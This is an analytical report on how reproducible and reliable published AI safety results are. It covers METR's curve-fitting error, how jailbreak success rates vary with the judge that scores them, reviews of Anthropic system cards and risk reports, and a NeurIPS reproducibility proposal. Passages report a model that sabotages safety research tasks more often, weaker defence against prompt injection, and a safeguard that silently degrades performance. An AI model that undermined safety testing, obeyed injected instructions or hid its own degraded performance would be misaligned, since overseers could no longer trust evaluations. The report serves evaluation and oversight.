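The published horizons were wrong because of a mistake in fitting the curves. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose the *h* and β that gave the best score for matching the results after subtracting a penalty of β². This penalty is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a curve from following noise too closely. It favoured a small β and so made every curve slightly too flat.

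Suppose a strong model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. If the slope β is 1, its success rate falls to 50% at nine hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.92, a curve through the same point falls to 50% at almost 11 hours. The test has too few very long tasks to show where the best models start to fail, so their horizons depend heavily on the slope. For a weak model that succeeds at only 10% of one-hour tasks, the flatter curve lowers the horizon from 6.7 to 5.5 minutes. The penalty therefore tended to raise the horizons of the newest models and lower those of the oldest, which made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

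METR disclosed the mistake itself. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. METR also published both formulas and a long reanalysis, because one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others". The reanalysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Analysis, all without the penalty | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
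| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as solved | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because the model has more successes but a shorter horizon. The slope is again the reason. A few careless failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks, so removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

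METR has made 34 of the tasks public, and leaving these out is a check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test during training. Without them, most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five open-ended AI research tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those in RE-Bench. METR thinks the scores are genuine and that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

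The adjustments for task length are much less certain. Even when METR timed people on a task, one person's time could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the method for removing this error relies on extrapolation. METR notes that most of the alternatives stay within its published confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. A reader who remembers only "12 hours" will still think the estimate is much more precise than it is.

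METR could have found the penalty by simulating results for an imaginary model with a known horizon of, say, nine hours and checking whether the software returned nine. Comparing the published horizons with each other would not have revealed it, because they were all consistent. A specification curve would also have shown early on how much the horizons depended on the choice of method. An overestimate like METR's errs on the side of caution when a developer wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but it is more harmful in a forecast of how fast AI is improving.

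### Openness and error counts

Most of the errors described here are Anthropic's or METR's and none are Google DeepMind's, but this doesn't show that Google DeepMind is more careful. If two companies each get 1% of their figures wrong, one that publishes 1,000 figures will have about ten errors, while one that publishes 50 may have none. A company's errors are also easier to count if it keeps a changelog.

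The card for Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages, and METR's mistake came to light because it printed the equations. If journalists or regulators ranked organisations by their known errors, organisations could most easily improve their rank by publishing less and editing silently. It would be fairer to check a random sample of figures from each company's reports against the stored results. The sample would need to be large. With 300 figures per company and an error rate of 1%, an auditor would expect about three errors from each, too few to tell a careful company from a careless one.

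## Attempts to reproduce published safety results

An auditor who compares printed figures with stored results can tell whether a company copied and calculated them correctly, but not whether a second test would agree with the first. People use the word "reproduce" for both kinds of check, and for a third. A researcher who doubted Model X's compliance rate of 1.5% could:

- recompute it, by taking the 200 saved answers and their marks and counting again
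- rerun the test, by sending the same 200 requests to the same model and marking the new answers in the same way
- retest the claim, by writing different harmful requests to see whether Model X is as safe as the card suggests.

| | Recompute | Rerun | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must provide | Saved outputs, marks and analysis code | Items, exact model version, prompts, scaffold, settings and grader | A precise claim and access to the model |
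| Faults it can reveal | Wrong sums, exclusions or formulas | Lucky runs; settings missing from the report | A test that measures something other than its name suggests |
| If the company has retired the model | Still possible | Impossible | Possible only on a successor |
| If the items are private | Possible from the marks, but nobody can check the marking | Impossible | Still possible |
| If outputs vary at random | No effect | Scores should be close, not identical | Scores should be close, not identical |

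Rerunning an evaluation can reproduce its errors. Anyone who had rerun METR's tasks and fitted the curves with METR's software would have got the same distorted time horizons. Recomputing the time horizons with a different formula exposed the mistake.

Retiring a model is a problem for reproduction mainly when the model runs only on a company's computers, since anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model. Benchmark developers often have good reasons to keep test questions private, because a future model may learn published questions in training, and some questions are dangerous in themselves.

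Random variation makes it hard to tell when a reproduction has failed. If someone tested Model X on 200 new requests from the same source, it would have to comply with at least 12, four times the original 3, for the two results to differ significantly at the 5% level. A second test that finds no significant difference is therefore only weak support for such a small count.

### Success rates of attacks on safeguards

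Researchers have studied reproduction most closely for jailbreaks, attacks meant to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked. Many use public requests and downloadable models, so outsiders can repeat the experiments.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) reports an attempt to reproduce a published jailbreak success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The answers were mostly empty or incoherent. The original researchers had counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse, so 43% may have been an accurate rate of non-refusals but a poor measure of danger.

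To find out how common this problem was, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate the harmfulness of each of 1,361 responses to jailbreaks, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the median rating for each response with the scores from nine automated methods. Of the seven methods built by other teams, five overstated success, by 0.15 to 0.48 on average. The simplest, a search for refusal phrases, was the worst and also tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Another method understated success by 0.16. HarmBench's classifier and the two methods that Souly and colleagues built were within 0.03 of the human ratings.

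This is partly because an attack can damage the model's abilities while getting past its safeguards. The model stops refusing, but its answers also stop making sense, and a scoring method that checks only for refusals counts the attack as a success.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reproduce 30 published success rates. The reproduced rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, counting gaps in either direction. This result counts against the general claim that such rates can't be reproduced, although the agents got a second attempt only when their rate was more than ten points below the published one.

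Reproducing a published rate normally means using the same scoring method, but Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tried eight attacks on three small downloadable models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the responses with three automated judges. The first judge searched for refusal phrases, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, that followed StrongREJECT's marking scheme. The table shows the average for all eight attacks and the results for two of them, each out of 150 combinations of request and model.

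| | Phrase search | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Attack A | 96.0% (144) | 62.7% (94) | 2.7% (4) |
| Attack B | 66.0% (99) | 0% (0) | 37.3% (56) |

Attack A was the most successful of the eight according to the phrase search and the classifier, and the least successful according to Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers it produced from one model and found that 31 only restated the request in English. The classifier isn't simply a stricter version of the phrase search, since it rated attack A far above attack B and Qwen3-30B did the opposite.

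The study can't show which judge was right, because nobody graded the answers independently. StrongREJECT's good agreement with human raters doesn't resolve the question, because Souly and colleagues used a different language model as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant, but a difference between 4 and 144 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

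They also point out that judges can be compared fairly only if they all score the same saved answers. Their paper states that the three judges did, but the thesis behind it doesn't fully specify which answers each judge received. The judges also differed in how they handled multiple answers to one request. The phrase search counted a success if any answer lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier received only one answer, picked by another model.

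The thesis's scoring formula also omits the conversion of ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. With the published conversion, an answer rated 3 for both specificity and persuasiveness scores exactly 0.5 and just misses the cutoff. A reader who instead divided the ratings by five would get 0.6 and count the answer as a success. Outsiders need the code as well as a description of it to recompute a rate reliably.

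The number of attempts also affected the results. On one model, an attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after Nguyen and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of each attack's attempts. In a separate experiment with no attack, none of the judges counted a success when Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests once. When it answered each request 100 times, the phrase search counted a success on all 50 requests and Qwen3-30B on half of them, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject.

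System cards often rely on language models as judges, and a company may update or retire the judge as well as the model under test. Souly and colleagues warn that results from a judge hosted by someone else may not be reproducible because of such changes. A developer can avoid the problem by saving the tested model's answers and using a judge that others can download.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and outside testers

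In an analysis published in July 2026, Simula compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reviewed the documents but did not test the models. Testing would have been nearly impossible at the time because Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide after an emergency US export control order.

Outsiders can't reproduce some of the strongest benchmark scores in Anthropic's card without its software, budget or settings, and other companies' cards had similar limits. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', but it left out some details about contaminated training data that its earlier cards had included.

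Simula also criticises a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outsider who reran an evaluation and got a lower score than Anthropic's could not tell whether the published score was too high or the safeguard had been active.

Even Fable 5's visible safeguards interfered with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when a safeguard flagged a prompt, testers got a refusal, which they could either count as a failure or replace with an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the older model took over on roughly 8% of tasks. If all tasks counted equally, the choice of how to handle refusals could change the score by up to about eight points. Outside testers could not run the same comparison on Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released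 it publicly.

Simula's sharpest criticism is that Anthropic disclosed worsening safety results quietly, beneath a "reassuring headline". Anthropic reported in the card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. It also reported that Mythos 5 was worse at blocking prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in the material a model reads, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

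The headline may have been the overall result of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. This is compatible with the decline the Institute found, because an average over many kinds of behaviour can stay level while one of them gets much worse. "Seven times" is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since it could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%, which would warrant very different headlines.

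### METR's review from the inside

METR's reviewers had the access that Simula lacked. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section on the risks from AI that speeds up AI research, and the company's policy sets a threshold for such AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold if Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research.

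According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

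The public sentence could pass any arithmetic check, because 1.97 is less than two, but readers would have taken it to mean that the company was clearly below the threshold. The company's own figures could not show which side it was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes, but Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in this work, thinks it already has.

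The review was part of a larger investigation, described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR had access to staff, internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not ask to run the models itself, so it recomputed and reanalysed Anthropic's results but did not rerun any tests. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

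Outsiders can't repeat this analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The public data alone may suggest a different answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

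METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence. The terms had been weaker for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review of another part of the same document. The reviewers saw only the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

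### A reproducibility rule for NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed that the conference stop accepting strong safety claims that no independent expert can check. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI are the least reproducible, rating reproducibility as high for ordinary image recognition tests and "near zero" for a system card's conclusions about large-scale risk. The ratings are their own judgements, drawing on published transparency scores, not counts of successful and failed reproductions.

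The rule would cover papers that use results from a very large or potentially dangerous model to argue that it is safe enough, below a threshold or ready for release. Authors would list each such claim, along with the exact system tested, the test conditions, the main uncertainties and the material needed to check the claim. For example, authors claiming that outside testers found no dangerous uplift would have to supply the test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, and the scope of the test set.

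This material would be public by default. If publishing it would be dangerous, a confidential panel could examine it and publish a statement on whether it was adequate. If the panel could not see it either, the paper could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model was below a threshold or fit for release.

In the proposal's own worked example, a training method "reduces" the refusal rate on harmful requests from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The example shows why someone should also read the claims closely.

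Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the main objections themselves. They answer the security objection by arguing that experts in other fields already review confidential material without publishing it, as medical ethics boards do with patient records. The panel would consist of five to seven unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes. Members would have to recuse themselves from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. Confidential review is a good answer to the worry about publishing dangerous details, but the risk of leaks remains, and the recusal rule would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers.

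The objection that this would take too many resources is harder to answer. Listing all of a paper's claims might take its authors several hours, which is modest, and the first year would only add questions to the existing checklist. Confidential review would need secure computers and legal agreements that NeurIPS doesn't have. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose starting it in the second year with at most five papers, and having safety institutes or evaluators such as METR host the material. METR's assessment of a single company took 11 weeks, so even five papers could be a lot of work if the panel did more than read the files.

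Companies may avoid the conference altogether to protect commercial secrets. The proposal allows confidential review of proprietary but harmless test software, and a single qualified reviewer could do it. Anthropic's cooperation with METR suggests that a company will sometimes show an outsider what it refuses to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the prestige of peer review to persuade companies to accept the rule. That may work for research papers, but companies already publish their most important safety claims in system cards, without peer review. The developer of Model X could ignore the rule unless it wanted to submit its card as a conference paper.
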